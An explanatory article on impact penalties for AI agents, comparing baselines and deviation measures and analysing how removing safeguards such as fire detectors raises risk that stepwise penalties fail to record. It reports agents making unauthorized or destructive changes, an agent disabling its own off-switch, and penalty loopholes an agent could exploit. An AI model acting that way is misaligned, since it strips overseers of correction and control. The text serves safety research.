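# Removing safeguards that raise risk without causing immediate harm

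## How an impact penalty works

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings. If the agent switches off a fire alarm and no fire breaks out, the penalty is close to zero because almost nothing in the building has changed. That may be too low, since people in the building are now at greater risk if a fire starts later.

### What a task reward leaves out

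The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step t, the agent observes the state of its environment, sₜ, takes an action, aₜ, and receives a reward, r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ and aₜ. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. If some feature of the world doesn't affect r, an agent following the best policy will sacrifice that feature for even the smallest gain in reward.

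Designers write the reward r with a task in mind. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. This reward penalizes the time taken but not breaking the vase, so the agent walks through it. The designer can add a term for vases, but then needs others for lamps and the cat.

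Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task is. They argue that the environment part is easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task. Their case for a general penalty rests on an observation from earlier work that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a fair first guess at the environment part. They call the penalty a coarse approximation, and it fits less well when the environment is not already how people want it, as when a house is on fire.

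Current agents, too, sometimes finish a task but change things they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, tested 11 language models. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. A score for task completion alone would count all these runs as successes. Many of them involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting and the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the rate of unauthorized changes among runs that met the goal falls to 4.1%.

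### The penalized reward

A designer could simply forbid lasting changes. But a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would also stop it from ever making an omelette, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, because broken eggs stay broken. Impact penalties put a price on change instead. At every step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the actual state after the action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure, d, is the formula that turns the difference between the two states into a number. The scaling parameter, β, sets how many points of task reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

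Some invented numbers illustrate how this leads the agent to spare the vase but break the eggs. Suppose walking around the vase loses the agent 2 points' worth of time, an omelette is worth 50 points, and d is 0.1 for either a broken vase or a few broken eggs, with the penalty applied once. If β is 30, the penalty for either breakage is 3 points. The agent walks around the vase, since 3 is more than 2, and breaks the eggs, since 3 is much less than 50. If β is below 20, it breaks the vase, and if β is above 500, it gives up on the omelette. The formula doesn't represent which effects are intended, so the agent makes the omelette only because the reward is larger than the penalty.

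The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a separate performance function. This function represented the designers' true preferences, and the agent never observed it. Outside a test environment, designers have no such function to tune against, because if they had one, they could use it as the reward.

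Too much weight on the penalty produces an agent that does nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties on the path an agent takes to its goal, tested the extreme case of training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome. Task success fell to zero on every random seed.

### Doing nothing, and three baselines

Most baselines depend on some idea of the agent doing nothing. Researchers define this as a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

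Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an inaction baseline in 2017, defined it as the world in which nobody ever deployed the agent. Lindner and colleagues note that this can differ from a world in which the agent is present but does nothing, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. For example, people step around an idle robot in a corridor.

The no-op is not always safe either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If the penalty compares the agent's actions with that crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The no-op is a point of comparison, and whether it is also good behaviour depends on the job.

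With the no-op in hand, the three standard baselines are easy to state. The right-hand column takes an agent that has acted ten times.

| Baseline | Symbol | What the state after ten actions is compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | s₀ | The world as it was before the agent's first action |
| Initial inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world as it would be now after ten no-ops |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world as it would be now after the agent's own first nine actions and then one no-op |

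The name "initial inaction baseline" follows *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field. Earlier papers mostly use "inaction baseline".

### The sushi and the vase

Using the starting state as the baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change, but in most places other things change too. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, observe that this baseline can penalize an agent when the hands of a clock move. The agent then has an incentive to stop changes that it did not cause and that nobody wants it to stop. Researchers call this interference.

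Krakovna and colleagues built a small test for this in a gridworld, a simulated room made of a few squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. The agent can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or pushes the dish off the belt on the way.

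An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference. Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0 under both of the study's more refined deviation measures. The dish is uneaten in the starting state and eating it is irreversible, so the agent keeps its penalty low by taking the dish away before the person can eat it.

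The initial inaction baseline removes this fault. The person eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing, so eating it doesn't count as a deviation. Every penalty with this baseline scored close to the best possible on the sushi test.

Measuring impact against a world where the agent does nothing has its own fault, which appears when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The agent should take it off and then stay put. But the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so after rescuing it, the agent is penalized for the difference between the two worlds at every step until the episode ends. If the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase in safety. It loses almost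 nothing by putting the vase back on the belt, and it keeps the 50 points either way. The agent therefore collects the reward, puts the vase back and lets it break.

This is called offsetting, where the agent undoes its own earlier effect to return the world to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues trace it to an omission in the task reward. Designers usually reward the moment of completion (the vase leaves the belt) but not the consequence that made the task worth doing (the vase survives). The penalty then applies to that consequence, with no reward to balance it.

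Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with this, using the similar case of a robot that rescues a vase from disposal, collects its reward and then disposes of the vase anyway. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the baseline is the world in which it took the no-op at that step. The agent is penalized for the difference once, in the step where it earns the 50 points. At the next step, the comparison starts with the vase already beside the belt. Staying put now matches the baseline, so putting the vase back would gain the agent nothing.

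Krakovna and colleagues extended the stepwise baseline to catch delayed effects, and in their tests every penalty that used it avoided both interference and offsetting. Each test environment was a room of a few squares designed to bring out one fault, and they present the results as a proof of concept. The results are good evidence that the incentives exist and that the choice of baseline can remove them, but they don't show how often the same incentives would matter in a large, messy environment.

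Turner and colleagues list two advantages of the stepwise baseline: an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, and no single action is penalized twice. So once the agent has switched the alarm off, the disabled alarm is part of the baseline from the next step on, and any penalty for the switch has to be applied at the moment of switching.

Preventing offsetting also has a drawback, because some offsetting is desirable. If a robot opens the front door, for example, people want it to close the door again. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline prevented harmful offsetting while still allowing the desirable kind.

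### Baseline and deviation measure are separate choices

A designer can combine any baseline with any deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations to find out which component causes which fault, and they attribute interference and offsetting to the baseline. A third fault comes from the deviation measure. The simplest measure they tried depends only on how easily the agent can return to the baseline state, so it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In one test, the agent could push a box either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to a place from which it could still be moved. This measure failed the test with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility, the measures that the two research groups proposed, passed with all three because they count how many of the agent's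 options an action removes or alters.

The split has exceptions. The simplest measure produced no interference in the sushi test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum throughout and had no influence on the agent's choices. Some measures that penalize only irreversible losses also avoided offsetting under the initial inaction baseline, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset. Each result therefore applies to a baseline combined with a particular measure, and the same caution applies to the penalty for a disabled alarm.

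### Where the designs came from and what use people make of them now

The formula and the baselines took their present shape in 2018 and 2019. The first version of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability. Turner and colleagues then proposed attainable utility and the stepwise baseline, and a revised version of the Krakovna paper compared both with the older options. All of this work used gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator to compute the results of the no-op, and they say the exact form of their measure is not tractable for anything much more complex.

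The scheme has lasted better as a concept than as software. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes side-effects research in terms of its baseline, which is often a world where the agent does not act. It stresses that this baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty for language-model agents, but compare the scores that a set of overseers give to a proposed action and to a cautious default. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite relative reachability as a precedent for their five-level scheme, which sorts an agent's tool calls by whether anyone can undo them.

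Other recent work does not use a no-op baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares each change an agent makes with a list of the changes the user authorized, so nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Training can also target a single side effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained a coding model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. General penalties were meant to avoid having to specify side effects one by one in this way. OpenAI could specify this one because it had already observed its coding models becoming more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits.

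## What changes when a safeguard is removed

If a warehouse agent switches off a fire detector, the actual world differs from the baseline only in the position of one switch. Everything the owner cares about, such as the building and the stock, is the same in both. But switching off the detector changes what would happen if a fire started.

The detector is a safeguard, which here means anything whose function is to stop, limit or reveal harm if a hazard arises. Review steps, backups and monitors are also safeguards. A hazard is an event that does harm unless a safeguard stops it, such as a fire or a faulty change to a program's code.

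### Latent effects and delayed effects

A latent effect is a change that leaves present outcomes as they were but makes harm more likely or worse if a hazard arrives. To test for one, pick a period, such as the next month, and compare the expected harm with and without the safeguard. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed, as judged at the time of the act. Removing the safeguard has a latent effect if both of these are true:

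- If no hazard arrives during the period, expected harm is the same with or without the safeguard.
- If a hazard does arrive, expected harm is greater without it.

This case is idealized, because real safeguards also have drawbacks. A detector, for example, uses electricity, and its false alarms interrupt work. Switching it off can therefore bring a small immediate benefit, which gives an agent a reason to do it.

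A latent effect is easy to confuse with a delayed effect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt. The vase is still intact one step later, so checking for damage then would reveal none, but if the agent does nothing more, the vase will reach the end of the belt and break. This harm is delayed. Disabling a fire detector has a latent effect, and someone who waits beside the detector will probably see no harm, because the harm requires a fire that may never start.

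Switching off the warehouse's detector disables something that would have prevented fire damage, but it doesn't start or feed a fire. Philosophers call this double prevention, because it prevents a preventer from working. The name comes from Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, who describes an escort pilot shooting down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles from the bomber it would have attacked. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. The bombing depends on the shot, since it would have failed without it, but the shot doesn't help produce the bombing, since no physical process connects them. Mumford and Anjum (2009), in *Double Prevention and Powers*, discuss a case closer to the warehouse, a sprinkler system that corrodes before a fire, and deny that double prevention is causation. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that disabling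 a sprinkler before any fire has started is not a cause of the damage, but shutting off one that is already holding back the flames is. The calculations below don't depend on who is right, because they assume only that the warehouse would probably have survived with the detector on, which all of these philosophers accept.

### The warehouse example

The numbers in this example are made up. A fire starts in the warehouse with probability 0.001 a day. If the detector is on, a fire destroys the warehouse with probability 0.05, because people usually arrive in time. If the detector is off, that probability is 0.80. The loss if the warehouse is destroyed is 1,000.

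With the detector on, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.05 a day. With the detector off, it is 0.001 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 0.80 a day. The difference is the risk increment, the rise in expected harm that comes from removing a safeguard, over a stated period:

risk increment = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 a day

In general, the increase in expected harm is the probability of the hazard multiplied by the extra harm it would be expected to cause without the safeguard. Here that is 0.001 × (800 − 50). This holds only if removing the safeguard doesn't change the probability of the hazard. If the agent also stacked cardboard against a heater, fires would become more likely, and the effects of the two changes would have to be calculated together.

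Over 30 days, multiplying by 30 gives 22.5. The exact figure is slightly lower, at 22.2, because the warehouse can only burn down once.

The chance of no fire in 30 days is 0.999³⁰, or 97%, and without a fire the warehouse ends up the same whether or not the detector works. Even when a fire breaks out, the detector doesn't always change the result, since some fires would destroy the building anyway and others would go out on their own. Overall, switching off the detector causes the loss of the warehouse in about one month in 45. An owner who judged the agent by results would therefore find nothing wrong in 44 months out of 45, and a loss of 1,000 in the other. The risk increment is about 22 in all 45 months, because it depends on what was likely when the agent switched off the detector and not on what happened afterwards.

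How long the safeguard stays off matters as much as the probabilities. If a night guard notices after one day and turns the detector back on, the increment is 0.75. If nobody notices for ten years, the chance of at least one fire rises to 97%, and the latent effect begins to resemble the vase on the belt. Estimating the increment at the moment of removal therefore requires a guess about how long the safeguard will be off.

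### How quickly the risk builds up

An agent can also weaken a safeguard without switching anything off, and the risk then follows a different path over time.

Switching off a detector raises the risk at once. The added risk grows by the same 0.75 every day until somebody restores the detector. Restoring it stops the growth, but people have still run the risk for the days it was off.

Skipping a check once exposes only the item that would have been checked. Suppose that one code change in 50 contains a serious fault, that a reviewer catches 80% of such faults, and that each fault that gets through does 100 units of harm. Skipping the review of a single change adds 0.02 × 0.80 × 100 = 1.6 units of expected harm. The next change is reviewed as usual, so the added expected harm stays at 1.6 however much time passes. This case also differs from the fire because the fault is either already in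 the code or not when the agent skips the review, and the probability of 0.02 reflects only that nobody has checked. A late review could still determine whether the fault is there, whereas inspecting the warehouse today can't reveal whether there will be a fire next week.

Stopping maintenance raises the risk gradually. Suppose the warehouse has a standby pump that feeds the sprinklers if the main pump fails. The standby pump sits idle, so nobody notices a breakdown until they test the pump or need it. It breaks down at an average rate of 0.1 times a year. Engineers test it once a year and repair any fault immediately.

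Just after a test, the chance that the pump is dead is zero. It then rises in an almost straight line to about 10% just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05

So the pump is unavailable about 5% of the time. The exact figure is 4.8%, because the probability that the pump has failed rises slightly less than linearly with the time since the last test. The formula assumes that tests find every fault, cause none, and are frequent enough that the failure rate multiplied by the test interval is small.

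If the agent cancels all future tests, the chance that the pump is dead t years after its last test is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which reaches 39% after five years. The table gives the average chance over each year.

| Year since the last test | With yearly tests | With no further tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 36% |

If the agent cancels the tests the day after the pump passes one, it adds no risk for a year, because no test was due. The added risk starts in the second year and keeps growing. The expected added loss is the gap between the two columns multiplied by the chance that the main pump fails in a fire and by the damage that follows. The agent never breaks the pump; it does nothing after the cancellation, and the pump wears out by itself.

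### Redundancy and order

A standby pump matters only if the main pump fails. More generally, the risk added by removing a safeguard depends on which others are still working.

Suppose a different warehouse has two detectors, each of which misses 5% of fires, independently of the other. With both working, the probability that both miss a fire is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With one detector, the probability of a miss is 0.05, and with none it is 1. Removing either detector while the other still works adds 0.0475 to the chance of a miss. Removing the remaining one adds 0.95, which is 20 times as much, even though the detectors are identical.

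This makes it hard to estimate in advance how much risk removing a detector would add. A designer might calculate the risk added by removing each detector while the other still works, and get 0.0475 both times, a total of 0.095. But removing both raises the chance of a miss by 0.9975, so the designer's total would leave out more than 90% of the added risk. The problem is worse if two agents remove one detector each, since either could correctly say that another detector was still working when it checked.

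Hall makes a related point by adding a bomb to his escort pilot case. The bomb is under the enemy pilot's seat and would have gone off seconds after the escort fired. The escort's shot is unchanged, but the success of the bombing no longer depends on it. Likewise, predicting what switching off one detector would do requires knowledge of the whole building, not just that detector.

The figure of 0.0025 also assumes that the detectors fail independently. If both draw on one power supply, a single fault can disable both, so the chance that both miss a fire is higher than 0.0025. Removing the spare detector then adds less than 0.0475 to the chance of missing a fire, because the spare was giving less protection than it appeared to.

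### Latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied industrial accidents, separated two kinds of human contribution to disasters in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect. A latent failure, which he later called a latent condition, is a decision or action whose damage can lie dormant for a long time, until the failure combines with a local trigger and gets through the system's defenses. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that live in the body without causing illness until stress or some other outside factor sets them off.

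The category of latent errors is wider than the latent effects defined above. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's glossary entry *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)* gives the example of a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump. The variety makes a nurse more likely to program one incorrectly, so the hospital has made the hazard itself more frequent without removing a safeguard.

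Reason's evidence came partly from the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. By Reason's reading, operators initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and organizations. He also cites two independent studies on the role of maintenance errors, in which the largest category of human problems was omission, meaning failure to do something necessary. Investigators recorded all of these problems after something had gone wrong, so the counts don't measure how often the same omissions caused no trouble.

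He also explains why organizations let such conditions accumulate. Money spent on production brings fairly certain results, and managers hear about them quickly. Money spent on safety brings uncertain results, and the feedback is mostly negative, intermittent and often misleading. It may become compelling only after a major accident. If the detector's false alarms stop work twice a week, for example, the warehouse owner sees the benefit of switching it off within days, and in most months sees no harm.

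Chernobyl is Reason's clearest example of people disabling defenses in pursuit of what seemed "sensible or necessary goals". In April 1986, staff at the plant's fourth reactor were about to test a voltage generator before the annual maintenance shutdown. The test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water to the reactor if the normal supply fails. They did, and the reactor kept running. Later it entered an unfamiliar and increasingly unstable state, and the operators, who now had to improvise, disabled its remaining defenses. Then the power surged and the reactor exploded.

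Disabling emergency cooling probably mattered less than the later removals, because emergency cooling protects against a loss of water and this accident began with a surge in power. But this first removal illustrates the latent pattern well, since it made no visible difference while the reactor was stable.

Reason wrote that his metaphor was far from a workable theory, and that it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. He argued that nobody can foresee every trigger, but someone with enough access to a system and enough knowledge of it can assess its existing weaknesses. Nuclear regulators now apply that idea in a routine calculation.

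### How nuclear inspectors grade a degraded safeguard

When US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors find a safety pump that doesn't work at a commercial reactor, they assess how much it matters without waiting for an accident. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), they estimate how much the fault raised the plant's core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel. To do this, they compare the plant in its degraded condition with the same plant in its normal condition. The normal condition is a baseline, as in an impact penalty, but the inspectors use it to measure a change in risk.

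The size of the rise determines a color. Inspectors can also use the large early release frequency, which covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to get away. Its thresholds are ten times lower. The 2026 manual lists both sets:

| Color | Rise in core damage frequency (per year) | Rise in large early release frequency (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
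| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Up to 10⁻⁷ |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

The NRC assigns color grades to conditions that result from poor performance by the plant's operator, such as a failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure. As the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the operator must have failed to meet a requirement or standard, and must have been reasonably able to foresee and correct the cause. If a pump fails through nobody's fault, the NRC handles it in other ways and does not give it a color. A Green grade does not excuse a plant from its safety requirements, because the NRC's manual states that plants must comply with all of them, however small the risk from a breach.

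In a 2008 case, a plant had a failure in an emergency diesel generator, which powers safety equipment if the grid connection fails. NRC staff estimated that the failure had raised the core damage frequency by 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, counting both internal and external events. That is one additional core damage accident in roughly 320,000 years of operation. The increase was about three times the upper limit for Green, and the staff graded the finding White. The estimate doesn't depend on the plant having lost its grid connection while the generator was out of service.

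The staff obtained the number from a computer model of the plant. Such a model lists events that could begin an accident, like a loss of grid power, and the frequency of each. For every event, it gives the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each chain of failures and add the results. To grade a dead generator, they set its probability of failure to 1 and run the model again. The warehouse calculation uses the same procedure with one hazard and one safeguard.

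The method also uses the exposure time, which the NRC defines as the period when the equipment couldn't perform its function in the risk model, including any time under repair. For example, a fault might raise the core damage frequency by 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year while it lasts. If it lasts one month, the rise averages 10⁻⁶ over the year, the top of the Green range. If it lasts two months, the finding is White.

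Inspectors start with screening questions, so they don't run the full model for every fault. Some of these questions depend on how long the fault lasted or whether a backup works. According to Morgan Lewis, a problem with equipment designed for earthquakes, floods or severe weather now screens as Green if it lasted more than 24 hours but less than 14 days. A containment isolation valve that doesn't work also screens as Green if another valve in series works and the isolation pathways are undamaged. The 2026 revision changed how inspectors separate minor problems from Green findings, but not how they evaluate more serious ones.

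Shortcuts like these can give wrong results when several safeguards are out of service together. An NRC task group on maintenance concluded that the existing screening could wrongly rate risky combinations as Green, and that the risk notebooks for individual plants weren't detailed enough to assess them. It recommended a separate process for maintenance, and the NRC now has one.

In 2018, the reactor at the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois was shut down for refueling. The rules require less emergency equipment to be ready during such a shutdown, so that workers can test and repair the rest. One of the plant's emergency diesel generators was out of service for planned work, and for part of that time a second generator, which the plant was relying on, was also unavailable. NRC inspectors found that the second generator's tanks of starting air were isolated and that staff had failed to notice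 this promptly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Clinton Power Station* reports that several workers had failed to follow several procedures over several days. The NRC gave the loss of the second generator a preliminary grade of White. As with the two fire detectors, taking one generator out of service was acceptable only because the other was supposed to work.

Nobody can check a rise of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year by counting reactor accidents. Analysts can check the failure rates of generators and pumps, which fail often enough for plants to keep statistics on them, but a model that leaves out a shared weakness or a type of accident will still give a precise-looking answer. The NRC tested its screening questions against incidents from 1996 to make sure they would not dismiss problems of proven importance. It had identified fourteen incidents that year with more than a one-in-a-million chance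 of leading to core damage.

The work is also slow. For findings that might rank above Green, the NRC aims to reach a final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem. It can take that long because the plant has usually been studied for decades and the operator can submit its own evidence, as the operator did in the 2008 generator case. An AI agent deciding whether to skip a check would need an estimate before it acts, often in a workplace where nobody has recorded how frequently the check finds a problem.

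## What outcome-based and stepwise penalties record

A standard impact penalty needs no such estimate, because the probability of a fire doesn't enter its formula.

Suppose the warehouse agent switches off the detector on day 1 and then gets on with its ordinary work. Day 10 is quiet. On day 20, a fire starts and destroys the building. The deviation measure counts 1 if the detector's setting differs from the baseline and 1,000 if the warehouse is lost in one world but standing in the other, and adds the two. It ignores everything else and treats a burnt detector as switched off. With a scaling parameter of 1, the agent pays these amounts:

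| Baseline | Day 1: detector switched off | Day 10: quiet | Day 20: fire destroys the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Initial inaction | 1 | 1 | 1,001 if the detector would have saved the warehouse, otherwise 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Absorption into the baseline

On day 1, the stepwise baseline is the warehouse as it would have been if the agent had done nothing that day. The detector is on in that world, so the agent receives a penalty of 1. On day 2, the baseline starts from the warehouse as the agent left it on day 1. The detector is now off in both worlds, so the agent receives no penalty. On day 20, the fire burns unnoticed and destroys the warehouse in both worlds, so the difference is zero, however much value the deviation measure assigns to the warehouse.

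Lindner and colleagues explain that the stepwise baseline includes the effects of everything the agent did before its latest action, so the penalty does not count them.

The agent's total penalty is 1, whatever happens later. The risk increment is 0.75 if the detector stays off for a day, about 22 for a month and about 780 for ten years. The penalty is therefore slightly too large if somebody restores the detector the next morning, and far too small if nobody does.

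### Paying for the fire

The starting-state baseline does penalize the agent for the lost warehouse, but it would also penalize an agent that never touched the detector. Even with the detector on, 5% of fires destroy the building, and that agent would then receive a penalty of 1,000 because the warehouse was standing when the agent started work. Its expected penalty is 1.5 a month for fires it did nothing to worsen.

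If the measure also counted stock, it would penalize the agent for every pallet that left on a truck, and the agent could reduce the penalty by blocking the loading bay. Turner and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a pallet moved towards a person. The agent with the starting-state baseline acted to stop the pallet.

The initial inaction baseline is fairer, but it requires knowing whether this fire would have destroyed the warehouse if the detector had been on, which is difficult to determine. In the example, 80 fires in 100 destroy an unprotected warehouse and 5 in 100 destroy a protected one. If those 5 would also have destroyed the warehouse without a detector, then a working detector would have saved it in 75 of the 80 cases, or about 94%. In the other 6%, the agent should not be penalized for the loss, but these percentages don't show which kind of fire broke out on day 20.

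The calculation also has to include the same fire in both worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. Its actions therefore have to be compared with what the person was going to do on that occasion, not with an average over everything that might have happened. In a simulation, a programmer can arrange this by reusing the same random numbers, but the paper says it is unclear how anyone could do it outside one.

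Without this matching, the baseline's day 20 is drawn separately and has a 99.9% chance of having no fire. The baseline warehouse is then almost certainly standing, so the agent is penalized 1,000 for any fire that destroys the real one, even a fire that no detector would have stopped. The zeros in the stepwise row also depend on matching. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post, notes that in a random environment the stepwise penalty partly measures the environment's randomness. An agent penalized for a fire because of that randomness would receive the same penalty if the fire had broken out with the detector on.

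If the matching works, the initial inaction baseline has the advantage that a penalty on realized harm can deter an agent from removing a safeguard, even before any harm has occurred. An agent that plans ahead and knows the probabilities can foresee the penalty that the removal may bring. On each day without the detector, there is a 0.00075 chance of a loss that the detector would have prevented, so the expected penalty is 0.00075 × 1,000 = 0.75, which equals the risk increment. The full expected penalty is higher because the agent is penalized for the loss again on every day after the fire.

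This works only if the agent's estimates are good and the penalty still applies when the fire happens. An agent that learns from its own experience would receive no penalty for a lost warehouse in 44 months out of 45. The episode, the period over which designers add up rewards, may also be short. Turner and colleagues' test episodes ended after at most 20 steps. If the warehouse agent's episode ends at closing time, it receives no penalty for a fire that night.

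Naiff and Goel describe a variant that makes this worse. The agent is penalized only for the increase in deviation since the previous step, and gets a credit when the deviation shrinks. Intermediate changes cancel out, so the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. An agent could switch the detector off on day 1, switch it back on just before the period ends on day 30, and incur no net penalty, even though the owner would have faced an expected loss of almost 22 in the meantime.

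### The vase on the belt and the falling vase

Researchers knew about absorption from the beginning. When Krakovna and colleagues set out the stepwise baseline, they pointed out that a direct comparison with it misses delayed effects. In their example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. By then, the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing at the last step only, when the vase was already on the belt, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the comparison shows no difference.

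Krakovna's later forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), has an agent drop a vase from higher up, off a high-rise building. The vase is still whole while it is in the air. By the time it hits the ground, the default outcome is a broken vase.

The standard remedy is to forecast what follows from each state. This is easy for both vases, because an intact vase in mid-air has only one likely outcome. The warehouse with its detector off will probably be fine, so a forecast of its most likely outcome would show no harm.

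Turner and colleagues gave an example with an actual safeguard, the agent's own off-switch. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Their penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and in this example the only other goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch at step 1 secures that goal, but an agent that waits can still disable it at step 2, so the difference between disabling it and waiting is only 1. Comparing the disabled switch with an actual shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count less. With the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments, that difference is 250.

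In tests, the simple version of the agent disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1, and at those weights an agent never reaches the goal. A version that used forecasts left the switch alone.

According to a reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the stepwise baseline "fails to penalize any delayed effects" when used without forecasts. Designers still choose this baseline for the two advantages that Turner and colleagues listed, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). The penalty in that paper compares the estimated value of an action with that of doing nothing at the same step, so its ability to catch later harms depends on how well those estimates anticipate them.

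### The open door

Absorption also affects what the agent does next. In Krakovna's forum post, an agent must open the front door of the house to go to the store. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door and whatever follows from it, such as strangers coming in, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

The 2020 paper turns this into a small formal model in which wind blows through the open door and knocks over a vase. From the doorway, the agent can walk to the store and let the vase break, or close the door first and save it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent leaves the door open, because the vase would also break if the agent did nothing. With the initial inaction baseline, the comparison is with a house where the door never opened and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

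A closed door is a safeguard, and the same problem arises in the warehouse whenever a job requires the agent to switch a safeguard off. Suppose the agent has to cut concrete, and the dust would set off the detector. It switches the detector off and receives a penalty of 1, which is reasonable. Once the dust has settled, the stepwise baseline adds no penalty for leaving the detector off, but it adds a penalty of 1 for switching it back on, because that is also a change. The agent therefore minimizes its penalty by leaving the building unprotected. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent would receive a penalty of 1 for every further day the detector was off, so it would switch the detector back on.

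Krakovna gives a starker example, in which an agent accelerates a car towards its destination and then holds a constant speed. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Doing nothing means driving through the light and hitting the pedestrian, so the stepwise penalty for hitting the pedestrian is zero, and the agent would probably be penalized for braking.

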